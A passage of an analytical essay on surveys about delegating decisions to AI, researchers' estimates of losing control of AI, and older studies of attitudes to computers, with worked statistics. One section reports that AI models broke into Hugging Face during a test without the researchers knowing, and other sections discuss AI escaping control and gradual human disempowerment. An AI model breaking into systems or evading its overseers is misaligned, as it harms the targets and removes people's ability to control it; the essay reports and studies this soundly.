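These figures are averages across the seven decisions, so 25.5% is a share of answers, not of people. The same person could want only humans to decide whether to release prisoners but be happy for software to identify fake news on its own. The rise in "human only" and the fall in AI with oversight are statistically significant, but the changes in the other two arrangements could be due to chance.

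Baumann and colleagues emphasize that most answers in both waves favored some mix of human and AI. Grouping the answers by who makes the decision is more informative. The share that gave the decision to a human, with or without AI advice, rose from 60% to 66%, and the share that gave it to AI, with or without oversight, fell from 38% to 33%. Even in 2023, nearly three quarters of answers gave AI some role.

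Opposition also became stronger. "Not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30% of answers, while "rather unacceptable" barely changed. Average acceptance fell significantly in four or five of the seven scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

### Loans and insurance premiums

In two of the scenarios, a company uses a customer's records to make a decision: credit history for the loan and previous claims for the premium. Baumann and colleagues scored the four arrangements from 1 for AI only to 4 for human only, though a note under one of their tables reverses the scale. The average score rose from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans and from 2.33 to 2.58 for premiums.

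On this scale, 2 means AI decides and a human checks, and 3 means a human decides with AI's advice. Opinion on premiums therefore moved from slightly on the AI side of the midpoint to slightly on the human side, and opinion on loans moved further towards humans.

The 0.26 rise in the average for loans could mean that 26 in every 100 people moved one step towards human control, or that about 9 in every 100 moved all the way from AI only to human only. The average also gives every step equal weight, although for an applicant the step from 2 to 3 changes who makes the decision, while the step from 3 to 4 only takes away the loan officer's software.

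Respondents wanted more human control over loans than over premiums but did not give reasons. One plausible reason is that setting a premium from past claims is close to arithmetic, and a customer who dislikes the price can look for another insurer, whereas a loan application can end in a refusal.

People with less education were more opposed to AI in both scenarios. On the five-point scale, those with only a general education rated AI loan decisions 0.25 points lower than university graduates did in 2022 and 0.53 points lower in 2023. For premiums, the gap went from 0.21 to 0.46. Baumann and colleagues conclude that existing inequalities grew during the boom in generative AI, but their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Each of these gaps has a standard error of about 0.10, so the margin of error on the change in a gap is

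1.96 × √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.28

The loan gap grew by 0.28, right at the margin of error, and the premium gap grew by 0.25, which is within it. The evidence for a gap in 2023 is much stronger than the evidence that the gap had widened.

### What two waves can show

The survey company used the same quotas and weighting for both samples, so the difference between them is reasonable evidence that opinion in the population changed, but it doesn't show who changed their mind. The 7.5-point rise in "human only" is a net figure. It could mean that 7.5% of answers moved to that option and none moved away, or that 20% moved to it and 12.5% moved away. Baumann and colleagues would have had to question the same people twice to find out.

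Showing that ChatGPT caused the change is even harder. It became available everywhere in Switzerland at about the same time, so there was no similar group of Swiss people without it for comparison. Anything else that happened during those 17 months could also have affected the answers. The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023, for example, may have made people warier of how banks make decisions. That would fit the finding that loans were the only scenario where acceptance fell significantly among men, but it can't explain why women became less willing to accept AI in medicine.

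Two survey waves also can't show when opinion changed, so a slow decline that began before ChatGPT would produce the same figures. US polls make this less likely, because the share of adults mainly concerned about AI hardly moved until December 2022 and then jumped by the following summer. But those polls used a different question, and their timing doesn't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from that of reading about it. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news stories about chatbots' errors and biases played a large part.

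Respondents may also have come to understand "AI" differently, as with Pew's older surveys. The questionnaire gave examples such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but someone in 2023 might still have thought of a chatbot that makes things up. That person could have answered the loan question differently without changing their view of credit scoring. Baumann and colleagues say only that the boom is "associated" with lower acceptance, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

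### Where Americans draw the line

In July 2026, the National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 US adults. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. For each of five decisions (who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, and who goes first for a medical procedure), fewer than 10% of adults would let AI decide unsupervised, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. More would let AI assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

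The researchers used an online sample with quotas, so the results depend on the same assumption as the Swiss ones. The figure for use is plausible. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a 2026 Quinnipiac University phone poll of randomly selected adults in which 27% said they had never used AI, which leaves about the same share of users. Pew's figure of 49% from February 2026 is lower because it counts only chatbot users.

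The Swiss and American respondents were about equally unwilling to let AI decide alone. Americans were about twice as likely to want AI kept out altogether, but this does not show that they are more hostile to it, because the surveys were three years apart and offered different answer choices. The Swiss average also includes decisions about fake news and insurance premiums, where people accept AI more readily.

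In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked US adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. The last two columns of the table are my own rough classification.

| Area | Some role | No role | Whom it affects | Does AI judge people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% | User | No |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 13% | Subject | Partly |
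| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 70% | 15% | Subject | Partly |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% | User | No |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% | Subject | Yes |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% | User | Partly |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33% | 47% | Subject | Yes |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 27% | 60% | Subject | Partly |
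| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% | Either | Yes |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% | User | No |

"Some role" includes a small one, so the 70% who accept AI in the search for financial crime haven't necessarily agreed to let it decide who is guilty. The 60% who want no role for AI in governing oppose using it even for advice.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to do various things. Twenty-three percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. The split was 32% to 56% for making unbiased decisions and 47% to 45% for providing accurate information. Many people who trusted AI to provide accurate information therefore did not trust it to make ethical decisions.

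### What separates accepted decisions from rejected ones

People want more human control when the stakes are higher, at least if the decisions are otherwise similar. In the two Swiss scenarios about a patient, men in 2023 rated AI diagnosis at 2.80 out of 5 and women rated it at 2.32, but they rated stopping therapy, which can be fatal, at only 2.07 and 1.83. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a similar difference in a Pew survey about eight healthcare tasks. While 78% of adults were open to AI translating for a patient, with or without human review, 46% wanted it to have no part in deciding health insurance claims, and 5% would let it decide them alone.

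The stakes explain people's preferences much less when the decisions come from different fields. Large majorities accept a role for AI in weather forecasting and drug development, where mistakes can kill people, but two thirds want it to have no role in matching people on dating sites, where a mistake may only waste an evening. Swiss respondents were also more willing to let AI diagnose a patient than to let it choose whom to interview for a job.

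Most Americans accept AI in five areas, perhaps partly because people usually check its work. In each area, AI produces a forecast, a lead or a candidate for people to act on. For example, researchers test a new drug before doctors prescribe it, and the police are supposed to investigate a suspect before a court convicts him. But the Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that Americans may be assuming more checking than happens.

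Another possible dividing line is whether a person uses the AI or is subject to its decision. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans about one example of each. In the first, a person with a legal problem asks a chatbot for advice. In the second, an AI tool takes the place of a human judge, reads the documents from both sides and proposes a settlement. The EU's AI Act treats only the settlement tool as high-risk.

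The figures from Rutgers University fit this distinction, since 68% of adults use AI for personal purposes and almost none would let it decide alone on a loan. Kennedy and colleagues' results fit it much less well. Someone who asks an AI about her faith is a user and can ignore the answer, but 73% of respondents still want AI to have no role there. People who claim benefits are subjects when AI searches for fraud, yet 70% of respondents accept that use. Perhaps most respondents picture a fraudster rather than themselves. When Pew asked people to imagine applying for a loan that AI would decide on, most felt more negative about applying.

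Whether a decision involves judging people could better explain why Swiss respondents accept AI less in hiring than in diagnosis, and why so many Americans reject it for juries and matchmaking. Hiring and parole were already unpopular uses of software in Pew's 2018 scenarios. Tech Brew (2023) reported that 71% of Americans in a later Pew survey opposed letting AI make a final hiring choice, and 7% were in favor. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does worse than people has fallen since 2023 by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but is essentially unchanged for hiring recommendations.

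This pattern has clear exceptions. Most people accept the use of AI to identify suspects, even though this means judging a person and the consequences are serious. Using AI to set insurance premiums is among the more accepted Swiss scenarios, although it involves judging how risky a customer is. People also object to AI giving advice about God, which involves no judgment of anyone.

I think a better predictor is whether someone could check the answer against facts. Facts can settle whether it will rain tomorrow, whether a payment was fraudulent, or what premium follows from a record of claims, but not who deserves parole, how a country should balance taxes and pensions, or when to stop treating a dying patient. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research that found people trust algorithms less for more subjective tasks. Health insurance claims don't fit this explanation well, because a policy's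 terms often settle them. Americans may simply expect an insurer's AI to look for reasons not to pay.

Wording could also explain some of the pattern. Kennedy and colleagues described the most accepted roles with verbs such as "forecasting", "searching" and "identifying", and the least accepted with "making decisions", "advising" and "judging". Many dating apps already use software to suggest matches, so far fewer people might have objected if Pew had asked about "suggesting people to date" instead of "judging whether two people could fall in love".

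Doubts about AI's ability are a simpler explanation, and they clearly matter. When YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals, 57% thought it was worse at judging court cases and 10% thought it was better. For choosing job candidates, the split was 50% to 12%, while for translation it was 19% to 47%. But 54% also thought AI was worse at driving, so their doubts aren't limited to tasks that involve judging people. They expect AI to improve more at some tasks than others. The share who thought it would still be worse than people at driving in ten years was 41%, down from the 54% who thought it was worse now. For complex ethical decisions, the share fell only from 58% to 56%.

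Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Most people evidently want a human involved for reasons beyond accuracy, or don't quite believe that the AI would be more accurate. Adding a human could make the result worse, as it did when inexperienced radiologists reviewed AI ratings in the mammography experiment.

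### Using AI more while refusing its decisions

People can use AI more and more and still want humans to keep important decisions. Over 17 months in Switzerland, ChatGPT was released and nearly half of respondents tried it, while the share of answers in favor of human-only decisions rose by 7.5 points.

The two trends would conflict if using a tool meant trusting it to decide, but a user can benefit from a tool she doesn't trust much. She can ask a chatbot for ten restaurants, reject eight of them and still have a good dinner. An applicant can't reject a wrong refusal and keep only the decisions she likes. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in a tool and unacceptable in a decision-maker. The Quinnipiac polls show this kind of use without trust. As The Decoder reports, the share of Americans who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who trust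 its information most or nearly all of the time stayed at about 21%. (The Decoder's headline has trust falling, but its own figures don't show that.)

The people who use AI and the people who would refuse its unsupervised decisions are largely the same. If 72% of adults have used an AI tool and at least 90% would not let one make an unsupervised loan decision, at least 62% of adults (72 plus 90, minus 100) are in both groups. Using AI every day doesn't seem to make people much less worried about it. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

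Some people use AI without having chosen to. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", and only the first two reasons suggest that they like it. People also don't usually choose the software that companies use to assess them. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* points out that consumers rarely interact with such systems and often don't know about them. A rise in chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that a bank's customers would accept automated refusals.

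A manager's views would be in tension if she used AI to screen job applicants but objected to another company using it to screen her. Rutgers University reports that 44% of employed adults use AI for work, but gives no figure for how many use it to judge other people.

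## Whether humanity will lose control of AI systems

Some surveys ask about AI systems that nobody could switch off or correct, and about what would then happen to humanity. These systems differ from the AI a company uses to screen job applicants, which the company can switch off. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of these surveys, questioning AI researchers four times since 2016. Pollsters have asked the public looser versions of the same question.

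### The question AI Impacts asks researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey by AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions. The question on control was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause the same outcome, without specifying how. The third question added a limit of 100 years to the general one.

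For a fourth question, all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
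| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effect of machines that outperform people is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The control question measures how likely researchers think it is that humans will both be unable to control AI and suffer a catastrophe as a result. A researcher who sees a 40% chance that humans can't control some advanced systems, and a 25% chance that this would be catastrophic, should answer 10%. A researcher who expects developers to lose control of systems every few months but always regain it within days should answer close to zero. The answers are therefore a lower limit on the loss of control that researchers expect.

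"Disempowerment" is also vague, since it could include a future in which humanity survives in comfort but no longer decides its own future. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, lists this as a serious limitation in the group's *FAQ* on its methods, because nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, so headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" probably overstate what the surveyed researchers meant.

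### Why the mean is three times the median

The researchers' median answer to the general question was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares their answers with those of AI models. The researchers disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 0% to 70% even after excluding the highest and lowest 5%.

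Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 65) / 5 = 16.2%

The most pessimistic researcher's estimate accounts for 13 of those 16.2 points. If she changed it from 65% to 15%, the mean would fall to 6.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Estimates can't go below zero, so no low estimate can reduce the mean as much as hers raises it.

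The median has its own weakness, because people tend to give round numbers, and a small change in opinion can leave it unchanged or move it from 5% to 10%. If the researcher in the middle changed his answer by that much, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only one point.

### How much the wording matters

The median answer to the control question was twice as high as the median answer to the general one, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have produced two groups with similar views.

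Most of this difference comes from round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was 51% on the control question and 47% on the general one, which puts the two medians on either side of the jump from 5% to 10%. The margin of error on the difference between those shares is

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 661 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321) ≈ 4.7 points

so the four-point difference could easily be chance. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, but fewer than 170 people answered each question that year. The two questions probably got about the same answer. Either researchers think that nearly all of the danger comes from losing control, or they react to the word "extinction" and pay little attention to the cause.

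The format of the question made a larger difference. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question. If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because respondents to the five-outcome question had to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. Assigning percentages to good outcomes as well may have reminded them how many other possibilities there are.

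Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that this explains the surveyed researchers' answers, because someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defense of the median, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that large wording effects count against the estimates' accuracy.

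People worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still had a median answer of 5%, so committed campaigners did not produce that result. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. This difference may arise because thinking about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

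### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake.

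The median answer to the general question was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. Portfolio reports the control question only in combined results for all three versions, which had a mean of 18.2%. Fifty-one percent of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. In 2023, about 47% of answers to the same three questions were at least 10%, with each question weighted by its number of answers. The rise to 51% is slightly larger than the margin of error on the difference, about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But a smaller share of researchers replied in 2024, and a change in who answered could also have caused the rise.

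Researchers' answers have not moved steadily in one direction. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The share of US adults who were mainly concerned about AI rose sharply over almost the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT.

More AI researchers are seriously concerned about AI spreading false information than about losing control of it. In December 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are not. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential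 risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

AI Impacts replies that only 4% of those invited took part in the London survey. But the two results could both be right even if both samples were perfect, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe at some point in the future and still name deepfakes, which already exist, as her main concern.

The answers from December 2024 were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from.

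### What the public expects

The survey question that comes closest to measuring whether the public expects humans to lose control of AI is from a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. At least 10% of adults therefore expected humans to lose control of AI but did not expect AI to destroy humanity. Answers to AI Impacts' control question can't show which researchers hold this view.

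These adults seem much more pessimistic than the researchers. 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more, while twice that share of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, which is a narrower outcome. This gap remains even if "somewhat likely" can mean a chance as low as 25%, but some adults may have said "somewhat likely" when they meant "possible".

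A Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 US adults in 2025 is harder to interpret. In Futurism's summary, 67% believed that AI will have consequences "beyond our control", but this can happen even when an AI does exactly what its owner wants. In the same poll, 71% worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, and 77% worried about political chaos caused by US rivals, who might use AI to spread disinformation. An employer who replaces staff with AI, or a government that uses it to fake a video, still controls the system. Only 47% said AI was bad for humanity, so at least 20% expected uncontrollable consequences but did not say AI was bad for humanity.

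Far fewer people expect AI to take power for itself. In a 2026 Johns Hopkins poll, nearly one in five expected AI systems themselves to gain the most power. This is a stronger prediction than the one in YouGov's poll, since an AI system could escape its developers' control and still have much less power than a government or a large company.

### Polling after the 2026 incidents

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running the test knowing. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg report. Poll questions about losing control of AI had been hypothetical for most people, but respondents could now think of a real, though temporary, loss of control.

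No pollster appears to have asked the same question about control before and after these disclosures, so it is not known whether opinion changed. YouGov could find out by repeating its 2025 question. If each sample had about 1,770 people, a change of more than about three points, or slightly more after allowing for weighting, would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures journalists have cited since then mostly concern policy. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. People could want that for reasons other than loss of control, such as job losses or deepfakes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

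In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said slower global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said faster progress would. Researchers may well have become more cautious since then. AI Impacts asked which speed would make them most optimistic, not which policy they supported, and answers to either question wouldn't show whether they expect humans to lose control.

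The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes the poll. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group thought too little is known to estimate it. There are no earlier results to compare these with, and the 50 people don't represent researchers in general.

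Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, shortly before the disclosures, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of this by the end of 2050. If the institute repeats the question, this figure will be a good baseline for measuring how much its forecasters' views have changed. But a higher figure would not necessarily mean that they expected more loss of control, because a cyberattack by criminals whose AI obeyed every instruction could count as such an event.

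### Everyday delegation and AI that nobody can correct

None of these figures can sensibly be added to the results on everyday decisions. The 56% of experts who answered No in 2022 are a share of people, while the researchers' 10% is a probability. A mean of 10% could come from 100 researchers who each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, in which case none of them expects it, or from ten who are certain of it and 90 who are certain it won't happen, in which case ten expect it.

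Someone can also expect users to lose control over decisions without expecting humanity to lose control of AI. Many of the experts in 2022 doubted that people would control decisions because they expected companies to design AI that steers users for profit. A company can only do that if it controls its AI, so someone with this view could reasonably put a low probability on AI that nobody can correct.

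Some researchers think humanity could lose control through everyday delegation to AI. Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences, until people cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At a bank, this might begin when managers dismiss the loan officers because software is cheaper. Ten years later, nobody at the bank or its competitors remembers how to assess a loan by hand, and the regulator uses AI to inspect them all. Every system still has an off switch, but using it would stop lending across the country, so in practice people can no longer correct the system, even though no AI has resisted them.

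There are also good reasons to treat the two as separate problems. Chin and colleagues argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Lenders, for example, have automated credit scoring for decades and can still change the software. AI can also escape control without having authority over people's lives. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, not deciding anyone's loan or parole. The remedies differ too, since a right of appeal might help a refused borrower but would not contain a model that breaks into other companies.

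The disagreement is largely about whether people could take decisions back after delegating them. Widespread automation would be much less dangerous if a country could return to human loan officers within a few months than if it had lost the people and skills needed to do so. The Hugging Face case shows that developers can lose control of AI even when people have not delegated everyday decisions to it, but delegation could make such a loss much more harmful, because a model that misbehaves while running a country's payments can do more damage than one confined to a single task.

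Both problems are also harder to solve if nobody can tell why an AI system acted as it did. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Sixty-one percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. Without those reasons, a borrower would struggle to contest a loan refusal, and an engineer might not notice that a model was pursuing the wrong goal.

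One scenario in the 2023 survey combined the two problems, with AI systems gaining great power while pursuing the wrong goals and people having less say in decisions as a result. Grace and colleagues ranked 11 scenarios by how much concern researchers thought they deserved. This one came tenth, although more than 30% of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question did not separate likelihood from harm, so researchers may have been less concerned because they thought the scenario unlikely, or because they thought a smaller human role would do less harm than the other scenarios.

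## How these expectations relate to general attitudes toward technology

Some people who expect to lose control over decisions may simply dislike new technology. If they would give a pessimistic answer to almost any question about it, a survey on control would measure little more than their general attitude toward technology. Most of the evidence, which goes back to 1963, counts against this explanation, although at least one pessimistic forecast is more common among people with a low opinion of computers.

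### Robert Lee's two views of the computer

In 1963, when few Americans had ever seen a computer, Robert S. Lee surveyed the US public about the "electronic computer", and he published the results in 1970. Noble and O'Connor (1986), in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, summarise his main finding as two independent sets of beliefs, one about the computer as an instrument of human purposes and one about it as a relatively autonomous entity. Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, describes these as views of the computer as a "beneficial tool" and as an "awesome thinking machine".

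If the view that computers are useful and the view that they are autonomous are independent, knowing that someone holds one doesn't help predict whether they hold the other. If the views were instead opposite ends of one scale, people who thought computers useful would rarely think of them as autonomous. For example, if half the public held each view and the views were independent, a quarter would hold both, a quarter would hold neither, and half would hold only one. People who hold both could be delighted with what computers do for medicine and still think that nobody is really in charge of computers.

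Lee's second view differs somewhat from a fear of losing control, because people who find a thinking machine awesome may be impressed by it or frightened of it. To see how the view and the fear are connected, we need to know what a correlation measures and how researchers derive two views from many correlations.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when two answers have no straight-line relationship, 1 when they rise together perfectly, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of variance the two answers have in common, which is 9% when r = 0.3 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

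As a made-up example, suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how much control they expect to have over decisions in 2035, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who guesses the average for everybody will typically be wrong by 20 points. If general attitude toward technology correlates with the forecast at 0.3, using it to improve the guesses reduces the typical error to

20 × √(1 − 0.09) ≈ 19.1 points

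which is hardly an improvement. But the same correlation looks more impressive when we compare groups. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who like technology more than the median person will also expect more control than the median person, compared with 40% of those who like it less. A newspaper could report that as a large divide. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither shows that liking technology makes people expect more control.

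Noise in the answers also weakens correlations. People misread questions, or would answer differently the next day. The reliability of a question is the share of variance in its answers that isn't noise, and the correlation we observe is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

If half the variance in the answers to each question is noise, the observed correlation is half the true one. A weak correlation between two single questions therefore does not prove that the underlying attitudes are unrelated.

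### Distrust and acceptance in an Australian library

In March 1984, the library of the University of New England in New South Wales introduced a computer catalog. Noble and O'Connor put a questionnaire on the same terminals the following month. Fifteen of its 48 items were statements about computers in general, taken from Lee's survey and a later study. The researchers discarded about a third of the responses because they were incomplete or gave the same answer throughout, leaving 271.

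Noble and O'Connor then used factor analysis, which starts from the correlation between every pair of statements (105 pairs for 15 statements) and looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would produce roughly the same correlations. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with three others, a single factor may lie behind all four. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which in this kind of analysis is the correlation between the two. Researchers name each factor by looking at which statements load heavily on it. Noble and O'Connor set the number of factors at two and named them "distrust" and "positive acceptance".

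| Statement | Average answer | Loading on distrust | Loading on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter | 5.7 | 0.614 | 0.055 |
| With these machines, the individual will not count for much anymore | 5.5 | 0.607 | −0.335 |
| They can be used for evil purposes if they fall into the wrong hands | 3.1 | 0.407 | 0.051 |
| These machines can make important decisions better than people | 5.8 | 0.325 | 0.318 |
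| They will help bring about a better way of life for the average person | 3.2 | −0.320 | 0.626 |

The scale probably ran from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement. If so, the average person rejected the idea that users are powerless but agreed that computers could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

Squaring the loadings shows that distrust accounts for 38% of the variance in answers about powerlessness and acceptance accounts for 0.3%. These figures are consistent with the independence Lee described, but they can't confirm it. Noble and O'Connor used varimax, a method that makes factors easier to interpret while keeping them uncorrelated, whatever people think.

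The correlations between the statements themselves are better evidence, because they don't depend on this adjustment. The paper doesn't print them, but multiplying two statements' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives an approximation. For "powerless to alter" and "a better way of life", it is

(0.614 × −0.320) + (0.055 × 0.626) ≈ −0.16

so people who felt powerless were only slightly less likely to expect computers to improve life, and the two answers share less than 3% of their variance. With 271 respondents, a correlation of up to about 0.12 in either direction could be chance.

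The result for "the individual will not count for much anymore" is quite different:

(0.607 × −0.320) + (−0.335 × 0.626) ≈ −0.40

Here the shared variance is 16%. If half of the variance in each answer were noise, the true correlations would be about −0.32 and −0.81. The first would still leave 90% of the variance unshared, but the second would mean the two statements measure nearly the same outlook. These figures are rough, since the two factors together account for only 32% of the variance in the 15 statements.

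The two statements concern different kinds of control. "Powerless to alter" describes what computers are like now, so it is closer to perceived control. "Will not count for much anymore" is a prediction, so it is closer to expected control, though it is so broad that people who agree with it may mainly be expressing a low opinion of modern life. In this sample at least, a low opinion of computers was associated with agreeing with the prediction but mostly not with feeling powerless.

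The statement that computers could make important decisions better than humans is odder still. Respondents rejected it more firmly than any of the other 14, and it loads almost equally on both factors. By the same approximation, people who agreed with it were a little more likely to see users as powerless (0.22), and perhaps a little more likely to expect a better life (0.10, which could be chance). People can evidently think a machine decides well without liking it. They may also see users as powerless because it is harder to justify overruling a machine that decides better than people do.

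### A large factor is not a large fear

Morrison repeated Lee's survey with Australian students and suggested that attitudes might have changed over the decade. The "beneficial tool" factor explained the most variance in Lee's results. Noble and O'Connor report that the largest factor in Morrison's results combined job losses, dehumanisation, unreliability and computers' power over people's lives. This looks like evidence that fear of losing control had grown.

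But a factor explains a lot of variance when people disagree with one another about its subject. If every student had been equally terrified of computers, their answers would not have varied and there would have been no fear factor. A factor also explains more variance when researchers include more statements about its subject. Its size can therefore be misleading. In the library survey, distrust was also the larger factor (17.9% of the variance, against 13.9% for acceptance), yet the average respondent disagreed with four of the five strongest distrust statements and was neutral on the fifth.

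A survey of accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore, published by Zoltan and Chapanis in 1982, is also evidence against a change over time. According to Noble and O'Connor, its largest factor closely resembled Lee's "beneficial tool", and the dehumanising effects of computers came second. Which factor comes first may depend on who answers and what the researchers ask. Morrison also reports that the students worried about the control computers could exercise over their lives. That finding is more relevant here than the order of the factors, but Australian students in the 1980s are hard to compare with the American public in 1963.

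### Distrusting computers and using them

Almost all of the library's respondents (95.6%) accepted the new catalog. Noble and O'Connor found this ironic, because many of the same people distrusted computers in general. About 18% of respondents scored more than one standard deviation above the average on distrust. Only 4.4% did not accept the catalog, so at least 13% of all respondents must have been unusually distrustful and still accepted it.

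The sample made this result more likely because everyone who answered had chosen to use a catalog terminal and complete a questionnaire on it. Someone who hated computers could have used the cards or microfiche instead.

Distrust of computers weakly predicted whether people intended to use the catalog again. Noble and O'Connor compared the third of respondents who distrusted computers most with the third who distrusted them least. On a scale where 1 meant most likely to use the catalog again, the most distrustful third averaged 1.33 and the least distrustful third averaged 1.03. This is a correlation of about 0.27, which explains less than 8% of the variance, and leaving out the middle third makes the link look stronger than it is. The paper describes the distrustful group as older, but its table gives them the lower average age, so it is poor evidence of how age relates to distrust.

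Students can also ignore a catalog's results. It would be more surprising if distrustful people had accepted a computer that decided who could borrow.

### Approval and unease in the 1971 AFIPS and Time survey

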